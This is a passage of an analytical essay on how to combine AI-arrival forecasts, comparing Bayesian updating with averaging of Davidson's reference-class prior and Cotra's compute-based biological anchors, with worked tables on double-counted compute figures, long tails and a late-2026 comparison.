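It is easier to overlook that r should depend on the model's answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 50% chance of being sound before seeing its result. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model names a single decade, and a sound model always names the right one. The forecaster's prior gives the 2040s a 3% chance, so a sound model has a 3% chance of naming the 2040s. An unsound model picks at random from ten decades, so it has a 10% chance. If the model names the 2040s, Bayes' rule lowers r:

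r = (0.5 × 3%) ÷ (0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 10%) ≈ 23%

The chance of AGI in the 2040s is then 23% plus 77% of 3%, or about 25%. With r left at 50%, it would have been about 52%. The value of r should fall further if unsound models favour dates within a few decades, which they may, since few people would publish a forecast for the year 2400. If 30% of unsound models would give a date in the 2040s, r drops to 9%.

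The result is still an average, but the prior now both supplies the probability to fall back on and affects how far the forecaster should believe the model. A forecaster who chooses r by judging only the quality of the reasoning behind the model ignores this second effect.

### A compute model as a noisy measurement

Most of the compute model's inputs are rough estimates, so the forecaster can treat its date as an imprecise measurement rather than judging the model simply sound or unsound. The date is probably somewhat wrong, but it is more likely to be close to the truth than far from it.

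Waiting times for AGI range from a few years to thousands, so it is convenient to use the base-10 logarithm of the wait in years, where 1 means 10 years, 2 means 100 and 3 means 1,000. Suppose the prior and the compute model's forecast are both bell curves on this scale, written as the mean ± the standard deviation. The prior is 2.5 ± 1, which gives a median wait of about 316 years and roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 32 and 3,200 years. (In Davidson's central calendar-year case, the median wait from the end of 2020 was 363 years.) The model's forecast is 1.5 ± 0.5, which gives a median of about 32 years and a two-thirds range of roughly 10 to 100. This resembles Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median arrival year of 2052.

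Bayes' rule weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The prior has a precision of 1 and the model a precision of 4, so

updated estimate = (1 × 2.5 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ 5 = 1.7

updated standard deviation = √(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The median wait is now about 50 years, with a two-thirds range of 18 to 140. The combined distribution is narrower than either of its inputs because two independent estimates provide more information than one. *Combining Expert Judgments* uses the same calculation in its multiplication rule.

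Averaging the same two bell curves, with a weight of 0.8 on the model and 0.2 on the prior, gives a distribution that is also centred on 1.7 but has a standard deviation of 0.75. The chance of waiting more than 1,000 years is about 6% under the average and 0.2% under the measurement update. Averaging therefore makes this chance about thirty times as large, even though the relative weights are the same.

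Much depends on how noisy the forecaster takes the model to be. The table keeps the prior and the model's reading of 1.5 fixed.

| Standard deviation of the model's error | Weight on the model | Median wait | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 36 years | 21 to 63 years |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50 years | 18 to 140 years |
| 1 | 50% | 100 years | 20 to 510 years |
| 2 | 20% | 200 years | 25 to 1,600 years |

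There is good reason to use a larger error than the model's own spread suggests. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the right answer, the answer typically falls outside more than 25% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation should be at least twice as large as people think. Doubling the model's error from 0.5 to 1 moves the median wait from 50 years to 100. One cause of overconfidence they describe is that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so. Compute models similarly leave out the possibility of a war or a halt to investment.

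The calculation also assumes that the errors in the prior and the model are uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the best combination of prior and model would be the model's estimate alone, 1.5 ± 0.5.

It is also odd that the update's final spread depends on the two standard deviations but not on how far apart the forecasts are. If the model had given a wait of about 32,000 years (4.5 ± 0.5), the result would still have a standard deviation of 0.45. Most people who found two sources disagreeing by a factor of a hundred would become less sure of both and wonder whether one was fundamentally wrong.

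### A separate likelihood for each period

The forecaster can also update without using a bell curve. For each period in which AGI might arrive, the forecaster estimates how likely a compute model would be to give the result it did if AGI were going to arrive then. The forecaster multiplies that likelihood by the period's prior probability and rescales the products to add up to 100%. Each of the simpler updates is this general method with a particular choice of likelihoods.

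This lets us see what happens to the long tail. In Davidson's central calendar-year case, the chance that AGI has still not arrived t years after the end of 2020 is 363/(363 + t). Suppose a forecaster thinks Cotra's result is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it arrives later, and that the result is equally likely whatever the later date. The prior gives arrival by 2100 an 18% chance, or odds of 0.22 to 1. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance.

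The table compares this with a bell-curve likelihood centred on the model's reading, 1.5 ± 0.5. Both updates start from Davidson's calendar-year prior.

| Still no AGI after | Prior | Updated, 10 to 1 in favour of arrival by 2100 | Updated, bell-curve likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years (2100) | 82% | 31% | 46% |
| 1,000 years | 27% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 years | 3.5% | 1.3% | about 1 in 10 million |

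The bell curve leaves more probability after 2100 than the ten-to-one update does, but almost none of it lies beyond the year 3000. The ten-to-one update divides the probability of every date after 2100 by the same number, so the long tail keeps the same shape as in the prior, and doubling a very long wait still only halves the chance of waiting at least that long.

The reason is easy to prove. Suppose the likelihood for late dates never falls below some fraction c of its highest value. The forecaster multiplies the tail by at least c times that highest value, and rescales by dividing by an average likelihood, which can't exceed it. So

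updated chance of waiting longer than t ≥ c × prior chance of waiting longer than t

If c is one-tenth, the update cannot reduce the probability of any waiting time to less than a tenth of its prior value. The update can remove a power-law tail only if the likelihood keeps falling towards zero as the arrival date gets later.

The bell-curve likelihood does keep falling, but it makes a forecast of 32 years about 270,000 times less likely if AGI is 10,000 years away than if it is 32 years away. That is hard to accept. Even if AGI depends on an idea that nobody will have for thousands of years, people in 2020 could have estimated the brain's computation, extended the trend in chip prices and arrived at a date a few decades away. Moravec did something similar in 1988 and got 22 years.

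A more believable likelihood therefore levels off at very late dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a model gives a noisy measurement of the true arrival date and a 10% chance that it gives an answer near 32 years whatever the truth. For very late dates, only the second possibility could explain the result, so the likelihood settles at roughly a tenth of its peak. This makes very late dates much less probable but does not rule them out. To rule them out, the forecaster would have to be almost certain that the model's answer depends on when AGI will actually arrive.

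Dividing time into periods complicates the update because, as *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* explains, the likelihood for a broad period depends on the prior. Suppose everyone agrees that a compute model's result has relative likelihoods of 10 if AGI arrives by 2050, 5 if it arrives between 2050 and 2100, and 1 if it arrives later or never. The likelihood for "after 2050" is then the mean of 5 and 1, weighted by the prior probabilities of those two periods. Davidson's priors of 9% and 80% give 1.4, while equal priors give 3. The evidence therefore favours arrival by 2050 by about 7 to 1 under Davidson's priors and 3.3 to 1 under equal priors, even though the likelihoods for the three original periods are the same.

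A forecaster can't safely borrow a likelihood ratio that someone else calculated for a broad period. "After 2100 or never" is particularly broad, since it combines arrival in 2110 with no arrival at all.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody knows these likelihoods, and they affect the result a lot. If the ratio in favour of arrival by 2100 is 3 instead of 10, Davidson's calendar-year prior rises from 18% to only 40%, and if it is 30, the prior rises to 87%. That range is wider than the range between the two most divergent sets of weights among Epoch AI's staff, which gave averages of 33% and 69%. More discussion may not narrow it much. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

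This is a strong objection to presenting an updated forecast as more objective than an averaged one. It is a weaker reason to prefer the average, because someone who gives a compute model a weight of 0.6 has also decided how far to trust its result. They just haven't had to say how often such models give short waits when the true wait is long, which is a question evidence could at least help answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes as they accumulate, and having independent researchers test the models' main assumptions. Until there is such a record, a forecaster can report the result for several ratios instead of choosing one.

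Another worry is that any argument at all can override a prior as spread out as Davidson's. This is largely true of the measurement update. With a standard deviation of 1 for the prior and 0.5 for the model, the model gets 80% of the weight. If the prior's standard deviation is 2 instead, the model gets 94%, even though the model is no better.

A forecaster who knows almost nothing about when AGI will arrive should learn a lot from the first rough estimate, but only if that estimate depends on the true date. If people can argue equally well for 2040, 2080 and 2300, a forecaster learns nothing from coming across the argument for 2040, because it was equally likely to appear whatever the true date is. The prior should then stay as it was, however vague. A compute model can be the best available argument about the date and still be weak evidence, because being better than the other arguments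 doesn't make its answer depend on the true date.

### Whether the order matters

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the order doesn't affect the result. A forecaster could start with the compute model's 1.5 ± 0.5, treat the reference class as a measurement of 2.5 ± 1, and still get 1.7 ± 0.45. Calling Davidson's distribution "the prior" may therefore seem to give it an unjustified special status.

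Davidson's formula shows that it matters little whether information is labeled "prior" or "evidence". With one virtual success, one observer might start with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and see ten failures, while a second starts at 1/20 and has seen no trials. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and after ten more failures both will give 1/30. Their beliefs are in practice identical, although half of what the second observer started with was evidence for the first. Kahneman and Tversky similarly distinguish base-rate data, which are a kind of information, from a prior, which is whatever the forecaster believed before the next piece of information came in. A doctor who examines a patient before looking up survival statistics ends up knowing the same things as one who looks them up first.

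The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't count against updating. In the measurement example, the reference class gets only a fifth of the weight because its spread is wide, and it would get the same weight if it came second. Davidson's label does show which evidence he left out, so readers know what they can still add. The order is harmless only if each new likelihood takes account of the evidence already used. That condition matters here because both forecasts use some of the same figures for computing power.

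The sound-or-useless update fails this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks Cotra's model and Davidson's reference classes each have an 80% chance of being sound. The chance of AGI by 2100 is 66% if the forecaster starts from Davidson's reference classes and lets Cotra's model override them if it is sound, but 32% if the forecaster starts from Cotra's model and lets the reference classes override it if they are sound. Whichever forecast comes second gets most of the weight, so the assumption of a complete override can't be right in both directions.

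For these two forecasts, it makes more sense for the compute model to override the prior, because Davidson built his distribution for people who had not yet seen such a model. The compute model then takes precedence because of the assumption that it overrides the other forecast, not because that forecast is called a prior.

The order of updating can still affect a forecaster's answer. Kahneman and Tversky note that when people adjust an initial number, they usually stop too close to it. Someone who starts from Davidson's 20% for 2100 may therefore finish lower than someone who starts from Cotra's 78%, even if they consider the same evidence. A forecaster can check for this by doing the exercise twice, starting once from each estimate, and comparing the results.

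## Compute figures that enter both forecasts

Updating Davidson's prior on Cotra's model makes sense to the extent that the model contains information the prior lacks. But Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to trials based on computation, and several of the numbers used in those trials come from a draft of Cotra's report, so combining the two forecasts uses these numbers twice.

### Trials based on computation

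In this version of the prior, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The count begins with the computation one dollar bought in 1956. Every tenfold increase takes about 231 trials, so it is easier to count in factors of ten. Davidson took GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as the largest run up to 2020. It used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million.

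The number of trials by 2036 depends on the price of computation and how much developers spend. Davidson took his projections of both largely from Cotra's draft. He projected that the price would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. Spending on the largest run reaches $100 million in his low case, which he considered conservative, and $100 billion in his high case, which comes from the upper end of her forecast. With the fall in price included, the computation used in the largest run grows by about 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 in the low case and 6.3 in the high case.

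Davidson also needed a first-trial probability for the new unit, and one of his methods derives it by comparing computation with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, during a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Combined with his usual first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with low spending and 13% with high spending. The high-spending figure rises to 22% if one doubling of research is equivalent to only one doubling of computation, and falls to 8.1% if it is equivalent to ten.

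Compute trials share an assumption with Cotra's biological anchors model, as well as data. As Epoch AI notes, the trials assume that larger training runs are a key driver of AI progress, which is also central to biological anchors. If that assumption is wrong, both calculations fail.

### The brain and evolution as reference points

Davidson's other method sets the first-trial probability using two estimates by his colleagues, both of which are also inputs to biological anchors. Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate was that a computer would need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the brain at cognitive tasks. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed 10⁴¹ FLOP over the course of evolution.

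From these, Davidson built three hypotheses. The "brain debugging" hypothesis, the source of the late start mentioned earlier, gives AGI no chance until a training run reaches 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks. The lifetime learning hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The evolutionary hypothesis puts the 50% point at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

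He didn't literally believe any of these estimates, and he conceded that they depart from the spirit of his report, which otherwise leaves them out. He kept them because their results were similar to those of his other method, which seemed to make the findings more robust. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both methods use the same price and spending projections.

What Davidson calls the evolutionary anchor starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP and reaches a 50% chance at 10⁴¹, which is 20 factors of ten later. With one virtual success, the chance of still having no AGI after m factors is 20/(20 + m). By Davidson's count, developers had passed 2.7 factors by 2020. (GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP is closer to 2.5, but the difference hardly matters.) The chance of AGI by 2036 with low spending is then

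3.3 ÷ (20 + 2.7 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

The table compares this with his other compute-based results. The next part of the section explains the log-uniform row.

| Basis for the forecast | AGI by 2036, $100 million runs | AGI by 2036, $100 billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| Research compared with computation | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
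| Average | 11% | 20% |

The evolutionary anchor gives higher chances than the lifetime anchor, even though its 50% point is 17 factors of ten further away, because it starts later. The lifetime anchor counts from 1956 and had given AGI about a 50% chance by 2020, so the failure to build it by then greatly lowers the later chances. The evolutionary anchor had covered little of its range by 2020, so the same failure lowers its chances much less. In the notes to the full text that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson explains that he didn't give the lifetime anchor the late start too because that would squeeze a 50% chance into the three factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. The result would be a 30–50% chance by 2036, which he thought unreasonable for such speculative hypotheses.

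The four approaches average 15% when low and high spending are weighted equally, compared with about 4% for calendar-year trials. The low-spending column is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *grok 4 training resources*, training xAI's language model Grok 4 cost about $490 million, nearly five times what Davidson assumed for 2036 in the low case.

Compute trials also account for a larger share of Davidson's overall forecast than their 30% weight. He gave half of that weight to the evolutionary anchor, a third to the lifetime anchor and the rest to the comparison with research, and he assumed spending of $1 billion by 2036. These inputs give a 7.3% chance of AGI by 2036, slightly below his headline figure of 8%. Slightly more than half of the 7.3% comes from compute trials, and almost two-fifths comes from the evolutionary anchor alone. Without compute trials, the forecast would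 be about 4.8%.

### An even spread between two limits

The log-uniform distribution gives the same probability to every factor of ten within a range. Davidson used it for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to need less than brain-debugging compute and very likely to need no more than evolution did. He set aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP and divided the other 80% evenly among the 20 factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, giving each 4%.

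By 2020, developers had passed 2.7 of these factors without building AGI. The 10.8% on those levels has to go, and the rest has to be scaled up to fill the gap:

chance for the next factor of ten = 4% ÷ (100% − 10.8%) ≈ 4.5%

Multiplying by the 3.3 factors in the low-spending case gives 15%. Multiplying by 6.3 gives 28%, or 29% in Davidson's table.

Training runs have grown much faster than in the low case. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10²⁷ operations. The low case implied about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2036, so OpenAI passed that level ten years early.

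At 10²⁷ FLOP, developers have passed six of the 20 factors. If no existing system counts as AGI, another 13.2 points have gone, which makes 24% in all:

chance for the next factor of ten = 4% ÷ (100% − 24%) ≈ 5.3%

The exact size of the largest run makes little difference. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give 5.2%. The forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives 5.3% again. Counting better algorithms matters slightly more. Davidson's calculation uses raw FLOP. If it also counted algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms had become a hundred times as efficient since 2020, developers would have passed eight factors and the next would have a 5.9% chance.

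Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Davidson assumed that after 2036 spending would stay flat and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, so a tenfold increase would take more than eight years.

This distribution already combines a prior with a compute model. The even spread is the prior, and it represents having no idea which factor of ten of compute will be enough. The limits come from estimates about the brain and evolution, as in a compute-requirement model. Each piece of information is used once, so the forecaster has no second forecast to average in and no likelihood to estimate.

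### What the upper limit does

Under Davidson's usual rule, each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. The log-uniform distribution has the opposite effect because it stops at 10⁴¹ FLOP, so each failure rules out one of a fixed number of possibilities and leaves more probability for the others. The evolutionary anchor covers the same range but follows the usual rule, which makes it easy to compare with the log-uniform distribution.

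| Largest run so far, without AGI | Next factor of ten, evolutionary anchor | Next factor of ten, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 2020 level | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (late 2026) | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 10³³ FLOP | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 2.5% | 17% |

Two people could accept the same facts about the brain, evolution and the record so far and still disagree about whether six tenfold increases in compute without advanced AI make it more or less likely that the seventh will produce it. Their answers depend on whether they accept the upper limit on the compute required.

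The argument for the limit is that evolution produced general intelligence with about that much computation, so developers with the same amount could at worst copy the process. But Cotra's figure covers only computation inside nervous systems, and simulating the animals' surroundings would take more, possibly a great deal more. It's also hard to tell whether evolution was lucky, because any species able to consider the question must already have evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was.

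Davidson held back 20% of the probability to cover such doubts. That figure is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. The chance for the next factor after 10²⁷ would be 7.1% with nothing held back and 2.9% with 50% held back. The distribution assigns no dates to this reserve. By late 2026 the reserve has grown from 20% to 26% of the remaining probability, because it lies above every level of compute that developers have tried. A forecaster who wants a complete arrival distribution has to decide separately whether the reserve means AGI in the distant future or never.

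### Counting the shared figures twice

In a linear average, the overlap gives Cotra's inputs more weight than the forecaster intended. Epoch AI's staff put a weight of 0.50 on biological anchors and 0.28 on Davidson's prior. After updating on the failure to develop advanced AI by 2020, about 28% of the weight within Davidson's prior is on compute trials. This adds about 0.08 (0.28 × 0.28), so calculations that use Cotra's price and spending projections have about 0.58 of the total weight instead of 0.50.

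Replacing Davidson's overall forecast with his calendar-year version would lower the average by only about one percentage point for 2036 and half a point for 2100.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in one forecast only if the other doesn't contain the same error. For example, if spending on training runs stalled for decades, both Cotra's dates and the compute-based part of Davidson's forecast would be too early.

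Double counting causes a larger error in an update. Moving from calendar-year trials to compute trials raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by four. Suppose a forecaster also thinks that Cotra's report justifies a fourfold increase in the odds, mainly because computation is growing so fast. This update raises the calendar-year figure to 15%, but it raises the compute figure to 41% because the forecaster has counted the growth in computation in both the prior and the likelihood. It raises Davidson's overall figure of 8%, which already includes some of the compute evidence, to 26%.

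The scaling laws behind the anchors to which Cotra gave most weight don't appear in Davidson's prior, so a forecaster who starts from the compute version could still update on them. The relevant likelihood is the probability of Cotra's result, given each possible arrival date, for someone who already knew the figures for the brain, evolution, prices and spending. Such a person could have predicted much of the result whatever the true date, so the odds should move by less than a factor of four, though nobody has a good way to say how much less.

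Allowing for the overlap can move the combined forecast further from the prior. In the earlier noisy-measurement example, the errors in the prior and the model were assumed to be unrelated, the model got 80% of the weight, and the median wait was 50 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the best combination gives the model 88% of the weight, and the median wait falls to 42 years. The prior loses weight because it is the noisier estimate and adds less information when it shares some of the model's errors.

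### The absence of AGI as shared evidence

Both forecasts also use the fact that nobody has built AGI. In a compute model, this rules out every requirement that training runs have met, so the forecaster must remove the probability on those requirements and rescale the rest, as in the log-uniform case.

Skipping this step leaves probability on compute levels that have already failed to produce advanced AI. A forecaster who used the log-uniform distribution in late 2026 without adjusting it would keep 24% of the probability on levels up to 10²⁷ FLOP and give the next factor 4% instead of 5.3%. Biological anchors needs the same adjustment, because some of its probability, including much of the lifetime anchor's, is on requirements that developers have since exceeded.

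Removing the same compute levels twice does no harm, because nothing is left to remove the second time, but reweighting the models twice counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster gives the lifetime and evolutionary anchors equal weight before seeing any evidence. The chance of no AGI by 2020 was about 50% under the lifetime anchor and 88% under the evolutionary anchor, so the weight on the lifetime anchor should fall from 50% to 36%. Applying the same evidence again would cut it to 24%. This mistake is easy to make with recently chosen weights, such as those of Epoch AI's staff, because they presumably already reflect the earlier failures.

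### Updating from the calendar-year prior

The simplest remedy is to start from the calendar-year version of Davidson's prior, which doesn't involve compute, and bring in compute evidence only through the compute model.

The drawback is that the prior then ignores how fast the field is growing. Davidson puts more weight on the other kinds of trial partly because they take account of more information about research inputs. This matters most if the compute model is unsound and the forecaster has to fall back on the prior. The largest training run is now more than three thousand times the size of GPT-3's, yet the calendar-year version gives the years since 2020 the same weight as any others. Someone who rejects every comparison with the brain might still think that growth on this scale makes AGI more likely. For that person, a fallback of 4.2% by 2036 is too low. If they give the compute model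 a 40% chance of being unsound, using 4.2% instead of 15% lowers their combined forecast for 2036 by more than four percentage points.

A compromise is to drop only the compute trials and keep the researcher-year trials and the allowance for impossibility, which gives the 4.8% mentioned earlier. This uses some of the information about growth but none of Cotra's numbers. Some overlap remains because the investment that pays for larger training runs also pays for more researchers.

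Even the calendar-year version may have some of this problem. Davidson warns that a forecaster might have chosen the first-trial probability while already expecting research inputs to grow quickly, or by looking at past projects that grew unusually fast. He tried to avoid this in settling on 1/300. A forecaster who didn't would have counted the growth in computation before using Cotra's report, and this would be hard to detect because the growth would be built into a single number.

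## Effects on near-term probabilities and the long tail

Cotra's 2020 forecast and Davidson's 2021 forecast are a good test of the rules described so far because they nearly agree about the years to 2030 but disagree sharply about later ones. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's 2023 review, Cotra's compute model gives an 8% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030, 39% between 2030 and 2050, 31% between 2050 and 2100, and 22% later or never. Davidson's prior gives 6%, 5%, 9% and 80% for the same periods. The calculations below ignore the compute figures that the two forecasts share.

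### One pair of forecasts under each rule

| Rule | Calculation for 2030 | By 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 6% | 6% | 5% | 9% | 80% |
| Compute model replaces the prior | 8% | 8% | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| Equal average of the whole distributions | (8% + 6%) ÷ 2 | 7% | 22% | 20% | 51% |
| Compute model sound with probability 0.8 | 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% | 8% | 32% | 27% | 34% |
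| Equal average period by period, static weights | (8% + 6%) ÷ 2 | 7% | 22% | 24% | 47% |
| Prior updated with likelihoods of 3, 3, 2 and 1 | (3 × 6%) ÷ 131% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 61% |
| Prior multiplied by the compute model | (8% × 6%) ÷ 22.82% | 2% | 9% | 12% | 77% |

Depending on how the same two forecasts are combined, the probability of arrival by 2030 can therefore range from 2% to 14%, and the probability in the long tail from 22% to 77%.

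The likelihoods of 3, 3, 2 and 1 describe a forecaster who thinks Cotra's result is three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2050 as if it arrives after 2100 or never, and twice as likely if it arrives between 2050 and 2100. Multiplying the prior by these likelihoods gives 18, 15, 18 and 80. Dividing each by their sum, 131, gives the updated probabilities.

A forecaster can average the two whole distributions once with equal weights, or average them again in 2050 if TAI hasn't arrived. The results differ only after 2050. At that point, the compute model gives a 58% chance of arrival in the next fifty years (31 points out of the remaining 53), and the prior gives 10% (9 out of 89). A forecaster who still weights them equally gets 34%. But the compute model gave only a 53% chance of reaching 2050 without TAI, against 89% for the prior, so its weight should have fallen from 50% to 37%. With the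 updated weights, the chance of arrival between 2050 and 2100 is 28%. The chance of no TAI by 2100, estimated from today, is then 51%, the same as when the forecaster averages the whole distributions once. Keeping the weights equal in 2050 makes this last estimate about four points too low.

### Replacing the prior and multiplying by the model

The two rows in which the compute model replaces the prior and multiplies it look like opposites, but they come from the same formula. A compute model's output is a probability distribution, not a set of likelihoods. To recover the likelihoods, the forecaster has to divide each probability by whatever the model's author would have said before doing the compute analysis:

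updated probability ∝ prior × (model's probability ÷ the author's starting probability)

If the author started from Davidson's prior, the two priors cancel and the model's output is the answer, because it already includes that prior. If the author started from 25% on each of the four periods, dividing by 25% makes no difference after rescaling, so the forecaster multiplies Davidson's prior by the model's output.

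Forecasters have no reason to start from 25% on each of these periods, and the result depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose a forecaster divides "after 2100 or never" into two halves, each with half of both forecasts' probability. The total product for the tail falls from 22 × 80 = 1,760 to 2 × (11 × 40) = 880. The tail's probability drops from 77% to 63% and the chance by 2030 rises from 2% to 3%, although neither forecast has changed. Dividing the tail into ten equal pieces lowers its probability to 25%. Multiplying raw probabilities for hand-picked periods is therefore not a usable rule.

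Replacement avoids this defect but implies a lot of confidence in the model. A forecaster who moves from the prior's 5% for 2030–2050 to Cotra's 39%, and from 80% to 22% for the tail, must think Cotra's result is about 28 times as likely if TAI arrives in those twenty years as it is if TAI arrives after 2100 or never. The likelihoods of 3, 3, 2 and 1 imply much less confidence in the model, so they leave 61% in the tail.

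### What moves each end of the distribution

Any weighted average of Cotra's 8% and Davidson's 6% for 2030 must lie between 6% and 8%, but an update can give a result outside that range. The likelihoods above give 14% because they lower the probability of the tail and redistribute it among the earlier periods in proportion to prior times likelihood.

The 14% chance of arrival by 2030 may look too high because it uses a likelihood of 3 for both that period and 2030–2050. The prior gives the two periods roughly equal probability, and equal likelihoods keep that balance, but Cotra's model puts nearly five times as much probability on the second period. A forecaster who takes that difference seriously should give the first period a lower likelihood. Lowering it from 3 to 1 reduces the chance of arrival by 2030 to 5%, while raising it to 6 increases the chance to 24%. As the likelihood rises from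 1 to 6, the probability in the tail falls from 67% to 54%.

Trust in the model shows the reverse pattern. Raising r, the probability that the model is sound, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability of advanced AI by 2030 only from 7.0% to 7.8%, but it cuts the tail probability from 51% to 28%. The weights can hardly affect the 2030 figure because the forecasts already give similar probabilities for that date.

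That agreement turned out to be a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold her projections implied. Spending and prices were close to her forecast. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, when she had expected an improvement of about 30%. She had said this was the part of the model she had researched least.

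On a logarithmic scale, growth of 10.7-fold is 1.85 times as fast as 3.6-fold. If both rates stayed constant from 2020, a requirement that Cotra's projection reaches in 2052 would be reached in about 2037. Her probability for 2030 would rise to roughly what she gave for the middle of 2038, or about 25% if the probability between 2030 and 2050 is evenly spread. The equally weighted average for 2030 would then be about 15%, twice the original figure. Changing the weights could not have made this correction, though it is only rough because the growth she projects slows over time.

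The tail is less sensitive to growth rates. Ten of the 22 percentage points in Cotra's tail cover the possibility that all six of her estimates are much too low, and faster growth does little to remove them. Even if it removed the other 12, the tail of the equal average would fall only from 51% to 45%, because 40 points come from the prior.

### Why medians jump

Forecasters often report a combined distribution by its median, but the median becomes unstable when the probability left after 2100 is close to half. The table shows results for different weights on Cotra's model in a linear average. It assumes that the probability of arrival is spread evenly within each period, and that after 2100 only the prior adds probability, with its yearly chance declining as in Davidson's calendar-year rule.

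| Weight on the compute model | After 2100 or never | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2052 |
| 0.8 | 34% | about 2070 |
| 0.6 | 45% | about 2090 |
| 0.5 | 51% | about 2110 |
| 0.4 | 57% | about 2170 |

Changing the weight by 0.1 moves the tail probability by just under six percentage points. The same change moves the median by about a decade near the top of the table, but by about sixty years between weights of 0.5 and 0.4, because the prior adds so little probability each year that the average takes decades to gain a few points. Epoch AI's published average of five models, which has a median of 2089 and leaves 46% after 2100, is close to the range where small changes in probability move the median by decades. If its probability of arrival by 2100 were five points lower, its median would fall after 2100.

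The mean wait under the calendar-year prior is infinite. The chance of still waiting t years after the end of 2026 is 369/(369 + t), and the area under that curve, which is the mean wait, grows without limit. Counting only the first thousand years gives an average of about 480 years, and counting the first ten thousand gives about 1,230. The mean is also infinite for any mixture that gives this prior a fixed positive weight, and for any update whose likelihood levels off above zero for late dates. Any finite "expected" year of arrival calculated from such a distribution therefore depends on where the forecaster stops counting.

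Single-number summaries have already caused confusion about compute forecasts, whose tails are much thinner. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several news reports that compared the year the group had once thought most likely with the date its new model gave when every setting was at its median value, and treated the difference as a delay. These are different statistics, which can be years apart even when the forecaster's views haven't changed.

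### The comparison in late 2026

The updated exercise replaces the prior with its calendar-year version, conditional on no AGI by the end of 2026, which avoids counting Cotra's figures twice. It also replaces the compute-based side with a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. The distribution puts 28% on the term ending in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later dates. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had put about 9% on arrival by the end of 2026. Removing those 9 points and scaling up the rest gives 21%, 38%, 14% and 26% for the same four periods.

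The prior gives the same periods 0.5%, 1.1%, 1.0% and 97%.

| Rule | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | 2037 or later | Part of that after 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 97% | 83% |
| Compute-based forecast | 21% | 38% | 14% | 26% | 0–11% |
| Equal average | 11% | 20% | 8% | 62% | 42–47% |
| Compute-based forecast sound with probability 0.8 | 17% | 31% | 12% | 41% | 17–25% |
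| Prior updated 10 to 1 for arrival before 2037 | 4% | 9% | 8% | 79% | 67% |

The last column gives ranges because Kokotajlo's published figures don't extend to 2100. He gave a 6% probability of no AGI by 2050, while Ord reads about 10% from Kokotajlo's chart, so the probability left for after 2100 can't be much more than 10% before rescaling.

Compared with the results for Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, the near-term probabilities have changed far more than the long tail. The equal average of the prior and the compute forecast gave a 7% chance of arrival by 2030, and now gives a 30% chance of arrival before 2033. The chance of no arrival by 2100 has fallen only from 51% to between 42% and 47%. Almost all of this remaining chance comes from the prior, so it would still be about 42% even if the compute forecast made arrival by 2100 certain.

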